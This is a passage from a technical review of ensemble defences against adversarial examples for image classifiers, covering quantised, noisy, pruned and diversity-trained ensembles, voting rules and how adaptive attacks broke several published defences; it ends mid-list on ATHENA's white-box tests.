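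Sen and colleagues had used a cruder rule, averaging the gradients of only the networks that voted for the winning class. A network entered or left the average abruptly whenever its vote changed, and once a wrong class was winning, the average excluded any network that still gave the right answer. This probably made the search less steady.

No loss could have worked so well against robust networks. Bernhard and colleagues reported results that suggest networks with 2-bit activations have almost no robustness of their own. They also found that the gradients of networks at different precisions were nearly at right angles, so examples made for one precision often failed on another. A joint attack can overcome this with a modestly larger perturbation. If two networks have equally strong gradients at right angles, a step along the sum of the gradients makes about 71% as much progress against each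 network as a step of the same size aimed at that network alone. As long as the gradients stay roughly constant, an attacker needs a perturbation about 1.4 times as large to fool both, and fooling two of EMPIR's three networks is enough to fool the ensemble.

Bernhard and colleagues tried to use the poor transfer in an ensemble of one full-precision network and four networks using 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble classifies an image only if at least four of the five networks agree, and otherwise rejects it. It classified 87% of clean images and got 90% of those right, so it classified about 78% of all clean images correctly, compared with 89% for the full-precision network alone. The ensemble rejected or correctly classified 44% of the adversarial examples made for the full-precision network with BIM, and 60% of those made with Carlini and Wagner's attack. Bernhard and colleagues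 consider the defence useless against an attacker who knows how the device implements the model.

### Noise between the layers

Random noise can produce many versions of one network without storing extra weights. In *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017) add Gaussian noise before every convolutional layer, the type of layer that scans an image for local patterns. In their main CIFAR-10 experiments, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 before the first layer, or 51 of the 255 brightness levels, and 0.1 before later layers. To classify an image, they run the network several times with different noise and add up the probabilities. The experiments use 50 runs, though accuracy on unattacked images stops improving after about ten.

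The noise has to be present during training too. When Liu and colleagues added it only at test time, the network scored about 20% on clean images. They argue that training with noise does more than teach the network to tolerate it. For small noise of variance σ², the average training loss is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[L] \approx L_0 + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$$

where L₀ is the loss without noise and Tr(H) adds up the loss's curvature in each direction in which the noise can move it. Training therefore favours networks whose loss curves less, and Liu and colleagues conclude that it limits how fast the loss can change. This step assumes that the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), which is not generally true of deep networks, and the approximation holds only for small noise. It makes some real robustness plausible but does not prove it.

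Liu and colleagues tested the defence with Carlini and Wagner's attack at several fixed values of c, the constant that weights success against distortion. At c = 0.03, Random Self-Ensemble scored 86.06% and the undefended network 8.93%. At c = 0.2, the scores were 34.75% and 2.19%. At the same c, the attack may change the images by different amounts for different defences, so a comparison at equal distortion is easier to interpret. At an average L2 change of 0.21, less than half the usual budget of 0.5, the attack fooled the undefended network on more than 99% of images but Random Self-Ensemble on only about 20%. Beyond an average change of 0.93, adding up 50 runs did worse than using one. They suspect that a strong attack fools most noisy versions, so the combined answer is wrong, while a single run is sometimes right by chance.

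Liu and colleagues adapted the attack to the defence by adjusting its objective to account for the noise. Whether the attack was strong enough depends on how well it averaged out that noise. Suppose the random part of the gradient at a given pixel is typically five times as large as the steady part. One draw then gives the correct sign about 58% of the time. Averaging over 100 draws with EOT shrinks the random part tenfold, and the sign is then correct about 98% of the time. Taking many steps with a new draw at each also averages out the noise, but less efficiently.

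Gradient averaging therefore removes any protection that came from confusing the attacker and leaves the robustness that the network gained in training. Using more runs per picture can't prevent this, because it only makes the network's output less random and so easier to attack. Before relying on the 86%, a builder should repeat the attack at a fixed budget with more draws and steps. Passing the usual checks for gradient masking is not enough, as Popovic and colleagues warned about networks with injected noise.

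Liu and colleagues also compared their defence with PGD adversarial training, which did slightly better but took about ten times as long. Faster training is a reasonable argument for noise layers if they remain robust under a stronger attack. A related method, randomized smoothing, adds noise to the image and makes it possible to prove that no perturbation below a certain size changes the answer.

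Noise can also be combined with many separate networks. Liang and Samavi (2021), in *Towards Robust Deep Learning With Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers*, trained 50 networks, added noise to the input when classifying and took a vote. They made adversarial examples for individual networks and sometimes superimposed two or three of these perturbations on one image. Without noise, the MNIST ensemble correctly classified 90.5% of the examples made for one network but only 22.2% of those with three superimposed perturbations. Attacking three of the 50 networks was thus enough to mislead the vote on most images, although superimposing perturbations also makes the change to the image larger. With noise, the ensemble classified 72.2% of the three-perturbation examples correctly. These tests used only 15 to 30 original images each, and none attacked all 50 networks together, so the high scores are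 weak evidence of robustness to an adaptive attacker.

### Dropping units at random

Stochastic activation pruning, which Dhillon and colleagues proposed in 2018, randomly sets some activations to zero each time the network classifies an image. Larger activations are more likely to survive. In a layer with activations h₁ to h_n, the defence makes r random draws, and each draw picks activation j with probability

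$$q_j = \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k |h_k|}$$

The defence keeps every activation it has drawn at least once and sets the others to zero. An activation with probability q_j of being drawn each time survives r draws with probability 1 − (1 − q_j)^r. The defence divides each survivor by that probability so that the activation's average value stays the same. For example, an activation that makes up 1% of the layer's total has a 63% chance of surviving 100 draws, and the defence multiplies it by about 1.58 if it does.

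Stochastic activation pruning is convenient because designers can apply it to a network that has already been trained, but this also makes it weak. The rescaling preserves each activation's average, so the pruned network behaves on average much like the original. An attacker who averages gradients over many draws therefore gets something close to the gradient of the original network, which was not trained to resist attacks. Athalye and colleagues classed the method among defences that relied on giving attackers useless gradients, and reduced its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.031.

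Random Self-Ensemble at least trains its network with the noise, so the weights can adapt to it. Anyone who drops units at random should also do so during training, then test the network with and without dropping. If robust accuracy is the same, the randomness isn't needed at test time.

### Pruned ensembles

Permanently deleting connections adds no randomness and leaves the gradients intact, so results from standard attacks are more trustworthy. A brief search for 2025 and 2026 studies of quantised or pruned ensembles found only one, *Two is Better than One* (Jung and Song, 2025). Its method starts with an adversarially trained network and uses the ensemble mainly to recover the robustness lost through pruning.

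Jung and Song prune the network in twelve ways, using four measures of a connection's importance and three portions of the training data for each. They then choose a small group of the pruned networks that rarely fail on the same adversarial examples and train the group together. The finished ensemble has 80% fewer parameters than the original. At test time the system runs the members one by one and stops when the combined prediction seems reliable enough.

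The table shows the results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. HARP is an earlier method that prunes a network while training it on adversarial examples.

| Model | Parameters | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained network | 11.2 million | 87.05% | 48.02% |
| One pruned network (HARP) | 2.2 million | 83.84% | 45.36% |
| Pruned ensemble | 2.2 million | 86.13% | 48.13% |

Essentially all the robustness here comes from adversarial training. If the test used all 10,000 images, the ensemble's lead over the original network is about eleven images, which could easily be due to chance. But the ensemble matches the original with a fifth of the parameters and runs 1.86 times as fast. On harder datasets, with 90% of the parameters removed, its AutoAttack accuracy was slightly lower than the original's, falling from 28.07% to 26.79% on CIFAR-100 and from 28.79% to 26.89% on ImageNet.

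When Jung and Song removed only half the parameters, the CIFAR-10 ensemble scored 52.35% under AutoAttack, more than four points above the original network. Without early stopping the score was 50.76%, so consulting fewer networks seemed to make the system more robust. Jung and Song suggest that members of a larger ensemble can conflict with one another. Alternatively, the stopping rule may interfere with the attack because it can abruptly change how many networks contribute to the answer, so this part of the gain needs checking.

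An adaptive test would target this rule. The attacker could try to make the first few networks confidently wrong, so that the system stops before it reaches the others. The tester should run this attack for every possible stopping point.

A builder could also combine adversarial training with low precision, but may lose some of the benefit. *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks* (Song, Fallon and Li, 2020) found that adversarially trained networks lose accuracy when their weights are rounded. The builder therefore has to measure robust accuracy again after rounding, on the network that the device will run.

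## Making the modules fail on different inputs

Whether a designer weakens the images or the networks, the ensemble depends on its modules making different mistakes. In the 2018 ensemble, the average module classified about 57% of the adversarial examples correctly. Suppose five such modules are each right with probability 0.57, independently of one another. A majority is right when at least three of them are:

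$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}\,0.57^{j}\,0.43^{5-j} \approx 0.342 + 0.227 + 0.060 \approx 0.63$$

That is a gain of six percentage points. With ten classes the vote can do better, because the correct class wins with only two votes if the other three modules all predict different wrong classes. If wrong votes are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes and a random draw settles ties, the correct class wins about 86% of the time. So even weak modules can produce a large gain in a static test, as long as their wrong answers differ.

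This calculation assumes that the modules' mistakes are independent across a fixed set of images, but an attacker can choose the image. Suppose a random perturbation within the budget fools each of the five modules with probability 1%, again independently. The probability that it fools three or more is then about 1 in 100,000. An attacker who tries a million perturbations should find about ten that leave the correct class without a majority, and PGD needs far fewer tries because it follows the gradient.

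### What different gradients are worth

A simplified model shows how much protection differences between the modules can give. Suppose each of k modules prefers the correct class to some wrong class by the same margin m, and this margin shrinks linearly as the attacker changes the image:

$$m_i(\delta) = m - g_i \cdot \delta$$

Here g_i is a vector pointing in the direction that reduces module i's margin fastest. All the g_i have the same length g, and every pair has the same cosine c, which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. An attacker who targets one module needs an L2 change of m/g along its g_i.

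To fool the average of all k modules, the attacker moves along the average direction ḡ, whose squared length is

$$\|\bar g\|^2 = \frac{1}{k^2}\left(k g^2 + k(k-1)\,c\,g^2\right) = g^2\,\frac{1+(k-1)c}{k}$$

The attack needs a change of m/‖ḡ‖. Compared with attacking a single module, the required change grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)c}}$$

| Cosine between gradients | 4 modules | 8 modules | 16 modules | Upper limit |
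|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.83 | 4.00 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 2.17 | 2.53 | 3.16 |
| 0.5 | 1.26 | 1.33 | 1.37 | 1.41 |
| 0.9 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

If the modules' gradients have any positive cosine similarity, extra modules soon stop helping, just as correlated errors limit the benefit of averaging on clean images. Even if the gradients are perpendicular, the gain grows only with the square root of the number of modules. If each module fails at a change of 1/255, an ensemble needs 64 modules with perpendicular gradients to resist changes of up to 8/255.

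The model leaves out several things that matter in practice:

- Real margins aren't linear. Two gradients can be at right angles at the original image and point the same way a short distance from it.
- Real modules have unequal margins and gradients, and the attacker can concentrate on the weakest ones.
- The modules may be closest to different wrong classes. This helps the defender, because the attacker has to raise one wrong class far enough in the average.
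- A majority vote needs fewer wrong modules than the average does here. With five perpendicular gradients, fooling three modules takes a change 1.73 times as large as fooling one, while fooling the average takes 2.24 times.
- Under an L-infinity budget, the gain depends on where the gradients differ. If their values at each pixel are unrelated, the square-root rule still holds approximately. But if each module relies on its own separate set of pixels, the gradients are perpendicular and the gain is zero, because the attacker can change every set by the full ε at once.

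Negative cosines are even better in theory. At c = −1/(k−1), the gradients cancel exactly and the model predicts that no perturbation can lower the average margin. In a real network, the gradients cancel only near the original image, so an attacker can get around this by starting from a random point some distance away.

### Ordinary ensembles

The natural baseline is an ensemble whose designer does nothing special to make the networks differ. In *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks*, Strauss and colleagues built ensembles of ten networks in four ways: using different random initial weights, using slightly different architectures, training each network on its own random resample of the training images (bagging), and adding a little Gaussian noise to the training images. On CIFAR-10, averaging ten networks with different random initial weights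 raised clean accuracy from 79.84% to 84.48%. The ensemble trained with noise scored highest under attack but only 76.87% on clean images.

Strauss and colleagues also ran eight steps of BIM with a budget of 0.02. The ensemble whose members had different random starts kept 52.32% accuracy when the attack followed one member's gradient, and 68.26% when it followed the average gradient of all ten. The second attack should have lowered accuracy more, so the search was probably faulty. Each step moved a value by 0.0025, so eight steps could only just reach the edge of the budget if they never changed direction.

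Stronger attacks remove nearly all of this apparent robustness. In *DVERGE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) ran 50 steps of PGD from five random starts on ordinary ensembles of three, five and eight CIFAR-10 networks. Accuracy was between 1.1% and 2.8% at a perturbation budget of 0.01, and 0% at 0.02.

*Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (Philippon and Gagné, 2023) compared a single network with an ensemble that averaged sixteen networks, at a perturbation budget of 0.031. Averaging raised the score under FGSM from 20.2% to 45.3% but didn't help under 200 steps of PGD, where the single network scored 0.7% and the ensemble 0.4%.

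### Diversity training

Networks trained separately on the same task tend to learn similar things, so several researchers have tried to make them differ during training. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) wanted each module to identify the correct class but rank the wrong classes differently from the others. If one module ranks "dog" second for an image of a cat and another ranks "truck" second, a perturbation that pushes the first module towards "dog" may not affect the other.

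Their method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), trains K modules together on the loss

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} L(f_k(x), y) \;-\; \alpha\, H(\bar f(x)) \;-\; \beta \log \det\left(W^{\top} W\right)$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss of every module. H is the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which is high when the ensemble spreads its probability over many classes. Each column of W contains one module's probabilities for the wrong classes, scaled to a vector of length 1. The determinant is the squared volume that these columns span. For two modules whose columns are at an angle θ, it equals 1 − cos²θ, which is 0 if they divide probability among the wrong classes in the same proportions and 1 if they assign probability to entirely different wrong classes.

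The entropy term is necessary because the determinant depends only on how probability is divided among the wrong classes, not on their total probability. Without it, the loss would be lowest with all the probability on the correct class. With the settings used for three modules on CIFAR-10 (α = 2, β = 0.5), the loss is lowest when each module gives the correct class a probability of about 59% and splits the rest evenly among three wrong classes that neither of the other modules uses.

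ADP lowered the ensemble's error rate on clean images from 6.78% to 6.56%, although individual modules made slightly more mistakes than ordinary ones. Training took only about 10% longer. Pang and colleagues reported 48.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 23.4% for an ordinary ensemble. The attack budget was 0.01, about a third of the usual 8/255.

Tramèr and colleagues saw no reason for the loss to mask gradients, so they expected standard attacks to work if run properly. Two odd published results supported this. Under BIM at 0.02, the ADP ensemble scored higher than an adversarially trained one (31.0% against 27.8%). At 0.01, BIM did more damage than PGD, although the two attacks are nearly the same.

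The step size probably explains the second oddity. Pang and colleagues used ten steps of ε/10, so the attack could move each value by at most ε in total. BIM starts at the original image, so it can just reach the edge of the allowed range. PGD starts each value anywhere within ε of the original, so about half the values start too far from the edge they should end at to reach it.

Tramèr and colleagues took the released ensemble and improved the attack one change at a time:

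| Attack at ε = 0.01 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original PGD, 10 steps of ε/10 | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| Brendel and Bethge's attack added | 5% |
| That attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

Using more than 250 steps made no difference. Brendel and Bethge's attack succeeded on the remaining images because it starts from an image that the ensemble already misclassifies, here one made with a budget of 0.15, and follows the boundary between right and wrong answers back towards the original image. The original tests had relied heavily on PGD and its close variants.

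A more basic weakness of ADP's loss is that it controls the modules' outputs only on unaltered training images, while robustness depends on how those outputs change when the image changes. Two modules can rank the wrong classes differently for an unaltered image of a cat and still both classify it as a dog after the same perturbation. When Yang and colleagues retested ADP, 60% to 70% of the examples that fooled one module also fooled another.

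### Error-correcting output codes

The modules can also differ because they perform different classification tasks. In an ensemble with error-correcting output codes, each module is a binary classifier that divides the classes into two groups. One module might separate cats, trucks and ships from the other classes, and another might separate cats, birds and frogs. Each class has a codeword, which is the string of bits the modules would output if they all classified it correctly. The ensemble combines the modules' actual outputs into a string and returns the class with the closest codeword.

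If any two codewords differ in at least d places, the ensemble can correct up to ⌊(d−1)/2⌋ wrong bits. Philippon and Gagné used 16 modules with d = 8, which can correct three wrong bits, so an attacker has to flip at least four. Their codes with 32 and 64 bits have d = 16 and d = 32, so the attacker still needs to fool only a quarter of the modules. A simple majority vote tolerates more wrong modules, so the protection has to come from how hard it is to flip several different kinds of answer with one perturbation. In the linear model, flipping four bits with perpendicular gradients takes only twice the change needed to flip one.

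Verma and Swami proposed this defence in 2019 and reported 57.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. Tramèr and colleagues traced much of this robustness to the last few steps of the calculation. A sigmoid function mapped each module's score to between 0 and 1, and the program then took a logarithm, applied softmax and took another logarithm to compute the attack's loss. At a score of 20, the sigmoid's output differs from 1 by about two billionths, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds away, so the gradient vanishes.

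Verma and Swami plotted accuracy against the perturbation budget and took the decline in accuracy as evidence that their defence wasn't masking gradients. But accuracy levelled off near 40%, even at a budget large enough to turn any image plain grey. Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm, and attacked the margin between classes instead of the cross-entropy loss. Combined with the repeated, targeted search described earlier, these changes reduced accuracy to less than 5%.

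Philippon and Gagné suspected that the modules had also been too alike, since Verma and Swami had arranged them in groups of four that shared most of their layers. They built versions with different amounts of sharing and attacked each with 200 steps of PGD at 0.031. They evaluated the image that PGD ended with, and also the last image along the way that fooled the ensemble:

| Ensemble | Clean | PGD, final image | PGD, last success kept |
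|---|---|---|---|
| 16 ordinary networks | 90.9% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 16 bits, layers shared by groups of four | 88.5% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| 16 bits, layers shared by pairs | 87.5% | 18.6% | 7.1% |
| 16 bits, nothing shared | 85.8% | 41.1% | 26.4% |

Separating the modules completely raised accuracy under attack from 1.4% to 26.4% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.7 points. Under Carlini and Wagner's attack with an L2 budget of 1.0, the independent ensemble's accuracy was 27.0%. Philippon and Gagné found that attacks on the ensembles with shared layers typically flipped more bits than necessary, while attacks on the independent modules often flipped only just enough. Longer codes did not help. With nothing shared, accuracy under the strongest L-infinity attacks was 25.0% at 32 bits and 23.6% at 64. Philippon and Gagné suggest that the modules' questions are harder to keep distinct when there are more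 of them.

The 26.4% is probably still too high. PGD fooled the independent ensemble on almost 15% of the images but then moved on to perturbations that failed, which suggests that its search was unsteady. Philippon and Gagné don't mention restarts or attacks aimed at each wrong class in turn, although both had helped Tramèr and colleagues against the original version. However, accuracy fell to about 0% at a budget of 0.08, so the gradients were of some use to the attack. The comparison is good evidence against letting the modules of a degraded ensemble share layers to save memory.

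### Separating the modules' weaknesses

A more direct approach is to find what fools one module and train the others to resist it. DVERGE, Yang and colleagues' method, is based on the idea that networks rely partly on non-robust features, patterns that help predict the label but that a small perturbation can change. Ordinary networks learn many of the same non-robust features. DVERGE lets each module keep some but tries to make them differ between modules.

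For each training step, it picks two images, such as a car x and a cat x_s with label y_s. For every module j, it then searches near the cat for an image that produces nearly the same values as the car in one of the module's layers:

$$x'_j = \arg\min_{z}\, \|h_j(z) - h_j(x)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z - x_s\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here h_j(z) is the output of that layer, which the method chooses at random in each epoch. The resulting picture looks like a cat to a person, but module j should classify it as a car. Every other module i then trains to call it a cat, by minimising

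$$\sum_{j \neq i} L(f_i(x'_j), y_s)$$

The modules take turns, so that each one learns from the current weaknesses of all the others.

This reduced transfer sharply. With three modules and a test budget of 0.03, 3% to 6% of the examples that fooled one module also fooled another. Yang and colleagues also tested GAL, a 2019 method by Kariyappa and Qureshi that penalises similar gradients, and found that more than 80% of examples transferred between two of its three modules. The table compares ensembles of eight modules on CIFAR-10. The transferred examples came from ordinary ensembles, while the direct attacks used the tested ensemble's own gradients.

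| Training method | Clean | Transferred, ε = 0.03 | Direct, ε = 0.01 | Direct, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 0% | 2.8% | 0% |
| ADP | 93.4% | 0% | 12.7% | 2.5% |
| GAL | 92.4% | 21.7% | 38.8% | 0.9% |
| DVERGE | 91.1% | 65.0% | 56.5% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 74.9% | 70.9% | 48.9% |

DVERGE works well against attackers who know nothing about it, and it lowers clean accuracy by only about three points. But when the attacker also used DVERGE to train substitute ensembles, accuracy on transferred examples fell from 65.0% to 32.0%. A direct attack reduced accuracy to 10.7%, so an attacker could still fool the modules jointly even though DVERGE had almost eliminated transfer between them. He et al. had seen the same with combined detectors. Yang et al. acknowledge that DVERGE needs adversarial training to withstand attackers who have the weights.

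The results agree surprisingly well with the square-root rule. Three DVERGE modules kept 37.4% accuracy at a budget of 0.01. By interpolation between the published figures, five modules would keep that accuracy up to a budget of about 0.0136 and eight up to about 0.0163, which are increases by factors of 1.36 and 1.63. The rule, which assumes perpendicular gradients, predicts 1.29 and 1.63. If the trend continued, it would take about 46 modules to match the 48.9% accuracy that adversarial training achieves at 0.03. The agreement may be partly luck, since the training settings also differed between ensemble sizes.

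Some of the gain also comes from better individual modules. Cai, Ning and colleagues (2021), in *Ensemble-in-One*, tested modules from DVERGE ensembles individually and found that those from larger ensembles were more robust. This makes sense because each module trains on altered images with their correct labels. Attributing a gain to the vote therefore requires testing the modules separately too.

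Cai and colleagues also point out that DVERGE's training time grows with the square of the number of modules, so 46 modules would take about 33 times as long to train as eight. Their method trains many paths through one network to resist attacks that exploit each other's weaknesses, then keeps only one path. They report that the resulting network is more robust than earlier ensembles of eight.

The average transfer rate can also be low when the rate between two of the modules is high. In one ensemble of five that Yang and colleagues trained with a larger ε, examples transferred less than before between most pairs, but 79% of those that fooled the second module also fooled the fourth. A builder should check the transfer rate for every pair of modules, in both directions.

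### Perpendicular gradients and smooth modules

GAL and later methods act directly on the modules' gradients. *PARL* (Alam, Datta and colleagues, 2021) penalises the cosine similarity between different modules' gradients, computed for the outputs of the first seven convolutional layers. Against PGD examples transferred from an ordinary ensemble with a maximum perturbation of 0.07, three PARL modules scored 15.65% on CIFAR-10, compared with 9.68% for DVERGE and 1.57% for ordinary training. Against direct attacks, Alam and colleagues found PARL only marginally better than the other ensembles and called its robustness "still quite low".

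*TRS* (2021) shows mathematically why perpendicular gradients alone cannot prevent transfer. Two modules can have decision boundaries that zigzag around each other, so that the boundaries cross at right angles almost everywhere but never lie far apart. A perturbation that crosses one boundary then usually crosses the other too. To rule this out, the modules also have to be smooth, meaning that their gradients change slowly as the image changes. A module is β-smooth if, for any two images,

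$$\|\nabla L(x_1, y) - \nabla L(x_2, y)\|_2 \le \beta\, \|x_1 - x_2\|_2$$

Suppose two modules have gradients of length 1 at right angles at the original image, and β = 0.2. Within an L2 budget of 0.5, each gradient can change by at most 0.1 and turn by at most about 6 degrees, so the angle between them stays between 78 and 102 degrees. At β = 2, each gradient could change by its full length, and the right angle at the original image would no longer limit the angle elsewhere within the budget.

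*TRS* proves upper and lower bounds on transfer that depend on gradient similarity and smoothness, and trains ensembles to have dissimilar gradients and smooth modules. It reports that these ensembles beat six other kinds under eight white-box attacks, and that both parts of the training contribute. The bounds apply to an example made for one module and tried on another, so they don't limit an attacker who follows the combined gradient. The linear model suggests that even perfectly smooth modules with perpendicular gradients only force that attacker to make a change √k times as large.

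Degradation could produce perpendicular gradients without any special training. If a module applies a linear filter to the image, its gradient with respect to the original image contains only patterns that the filter lets through. If one module receives only coarse patterns and another only fine patterns, with no overlap, their gradients are perpendicular at every image, even if the modules are not smooth. By contrast, the three resizing modules in the 2018 ensemble all kept the same coarse patterns. Non-overlapping filters would need to be tested to see whether each module can still classify well with so little of the image, because smaller margins could easily cancel a gain of √k.

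### Diversity methods in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still treat these methods as the standard ensemble defences. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (October 2026) lists ADP, GAL, DVERGE and TRS, and *Learning from Peers* (2025) lists the same four first, followed by newer methods. Some newer methods no longer rely on diversity alone. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes work that adds adversarial training against several publicly available models, and other work that saves time by training on faster but weaker attacks.

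*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) cites MORA, an attack on ensembles that adjusts the weight given to each module. A builder should test with an attack of this kind as well as with PGD on the combined loss, because PGD on a fixed average can keep targeting modules it has already fooled.

Once the modules are adversarially trained, the choice of diversity method makes little difference. Jung and Song tried four diversity losses in their pruned CIFAR-10 ensemble, including those of ADP, GAL and DVERGE. Accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 46.87% with ADP to 48.13% with DVERGE for one architecture, and from 45.83% to 47.49% for another.

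## Choosing the number of modules and the voting rule

After training the modules, the designer has to decide how many to run and how to combine their outputs into one label. The usual voting rules can give different labels for the same outputs, and they differ in how many modules an attacker has to fool.

### Six rules applied to one picture

The table shows made-up outputs of three modules for one picture. Each cell gives the logit, with the probability in brackets.

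| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module 1 | 1.0 (27%) | 1.4 (40%) | 1.2 (33%) |
| Module 2 | −4.0 (0%) | 1.4 (55%) | 1.2 (45%) |
| Module 3 | 5.0 (98%) | 0.0 (1%) | 1.0 (2%) |
| Sum of logits | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Sum of probabilities | 1.25 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

Six common rules give four different results:

| Rule | Result | Fewest modules an attacker must fool |
|---|---|---|
| Sum the probabilities | Cat | One |
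| Average the logits | Truck | One |
| Majority vote | Dog | Two |
| Vote over each module's top two classes | Truck | One |
| Pick one module at random | Dog two times in three, otherwise cat | One for an occasional error, three for a certain one |
| Reject unless all agree | No label | Three for a wrong label, one for a rejection |

Suppose the picture shows a dog, so the attacker has fooled only module 3. When the ensemble sums probabilities, that module is confident enough to outweigh the other two. Averaging logits ranks the classes in the same order as multiplying probabilities, so a very low score from one module can almost rule out a class. Here module 2 gives "cat" a very low score and module 3 pulls down the score for "dog", so "truck" wins even though no module ranks it first.

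The top-two vote is meant to help when a module with low confidence ranks the correct class second. But it also gives a vote to the runner-up in every module that ranks the correct class first. If all three modules correctly ranked "dog" first and "truck" second, the two classes would tie without the attacker fooling any of them.

### Why majority voting does badly

Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) found in *MORA* that majority voting is usually less robust than summing, although it looks safer judging by the number of modules an attacker has to fool. They attacked the same CIFAR-10 ensembles under three voting rules, using an attack that weights each module by how strongly its output affects the ensemble's decision and updates the weights at every step. A vote has no useful gradient, so they replaced each module's vote with a softmax of its logits divided by 0.1. If a module's two leading logits are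 2.0 and 1.8, the division raises the leader's share from 55% to 88%, closer to a whole vote.

The table shows accuracy under their strongest attack for ensembles of eight modules. The budget was 0.01, except in the last row, where it was 0.03.

| Training method | Summed probabilities | Majority vote | Averaged logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 1.3% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| GAL | 27.4% | 20.2% | 30.7% |
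| TRS | 15.6% | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| DVERGE | 55.6% | 46.1% | 60.5% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 39.4% | 34.0% | 39.4% |

The choice of voting rule changed clean accuracy by less than one point. Under averaged logits, fooling two of the eight modules was typically enough to fool the ensemble, yet this rule was the most robust, or tied for most robust, in every row. Robustness depends on the size of the change the attacker needs, not the number of modules it fools. A vote gives a module that is 51% confident the same weight as one that is 98% confident, so the attacker only has to push half the modules slightly past their decision boundaries. With averaging, modules that are still confidently right compensate for those that are slightly wrong. The linear model of perpendicular gradients also predicts that an average is harder to fool than a majority vote.

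Robustness is also easier to measure when the ensemble averages logits. For the GAL ensemble with averaged logits, accuracy was 30.9% under AutoAttack, almost the same as under the strongest attack. With majority voting, AutoAttack gave 31.4%, which was 11 points too high, and PGD gave 49.6%.

The modules in these tests shared an architecture and saw undegraded images, so their logits were probably on similar scales. The scales may differ more in a degraded ensemble, for example if blurring makes one module less confident than the rest. A builder should compare the spread of each module's logits on held-out images before averaging them. The CrossMax rule, part of the multi-resolution ensemble covered in the next section, adjusts the logits to stop one module from dominating.

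Yu and colleagues also varied the number of modules. With summed probabilities and a budget of 0.01, increasing the number of DVERGE modules from three to eight raised accuracy under attack from 25.3% to 55.6%. With adversarial training added and a budget of 0.03, the same increase lowered accuracy under attack from 42.7% to 39.4%, while clean accuracy rose from 83.8% to 86.7%. More modules therefore don't guarantee more robustness, even when they improve clean accuracy.

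### ATHENA and its 72 modules

*ATHENA* (Meng, Su and colleagues, 2020) is the largest test of many weak modules. One version of the paper is titled *Ensembles of Many Diverse Weak Defenses can be Strong*. It is partly a response to He and colleagues, who had found that combining weak defences does not make a strong one. Meng and colleagues argue that two or three weak defences are too few, and that a large and varied collection would do better.

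They trained 72 modules for MNIST and 22 for CIFAR-100, each on images altered by one transformation. The transformations include rotations by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, flips, shifts, blurs, added noise, fewer colours, and JPEG and PNG compression. Not all of these are degradations, since a flip can be undone and PNG compression loses no information. The undefended networks' accuracy on unattacked images was 99.01% for MNIST and 75.54% for CIFAR-100.

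To measure diversity, Meng and colleagues take the set S_i of images that module i classifies correctly and compute

$$\psi = \min_i |S_i| - \Big|\bigcap_i S_i\Big|$$

This measure is the number of images that the weakest module gets right, minus the number that every module gets right. It increases when the modules are individually accurate but get different images right.

The measure can't predict how well a vote will work. Suppose three modules are each right on 60 of 100 images, and all three are right on the same 40, so that ψ is 20. If each module's other 20 correct answers are on images that the other two get wrong, a majority is right on only 40 images. If each of those answers is shared with exactly one other module, a majority is right on 70. The measure also tends to rise as modules are added, because a new module can shrink but never enlarge the set of images that all of them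 get right.

Meng and colleagues built five ensembles of each size from 2 to 14, using randomly chosen CIFAR-100 modules. Larger ensembles were more diverse by this measure, and the worst of the five at each size usually made fewer errors as size increased. Against one setting of Carlini and Wagner's attack, the worst ensemble's error rate fell from 50% to 26%. But the adversarial examples were made to fool the undefended network, so the result shows only that more modules help against a static attack.

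### ATHENA at each level of attacker knowledge

The first set of tests used attackers who knew the undefended network but not the defence. Meng and colleagues counted errors only on images that the undefended network had originally classified correctly. Under one setting of JSMA, an attack that changes a few influential pixels, a randomly picked module misclassified 52.25% of the CIFAR-100 images. Averaging the logits of all 22 modules cut this to 34.64%, compared with 50.4% for an adversarially trained network. ATHENA did better than both that network and randomized smoothing in most of these tests, but it fell 2 to 4 points behind the better of the two against the strongest versions of four attacks. The comparison favours ATHENA because adversarial training is designed to withstand attacks on the network itself, which is a much harder test.

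For the black-box tests, Meng and colleagues used 12 modules and summed their probabilities. The attacker sent up to 5,000 images to the ensemble, trained a substitute network on the labels it returned, and attacked the substitute. For BIM attacks with one of the larger budgets, 72.24% of the resulting examples also fooled the undefended network, and 60.24% fooled the ATHENA ensemble.

ATHENA did better against HopSkipJump, which searches for the decision boundary using only predicted labels. With 100 to 5,000 queries, the attack needed an average L2 change 1.4 to 16.5 times as large as it did against the undefended network. Some of that increase could come from an unfinished search, or from random noise in the modules if any of the 12 used it.

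For the white-box tests, Meng and colleagues first tried a greedy attack on the majority vote of the 22 CIFAR-100 modules:

1. Pick a module that still classifies the image correctly.
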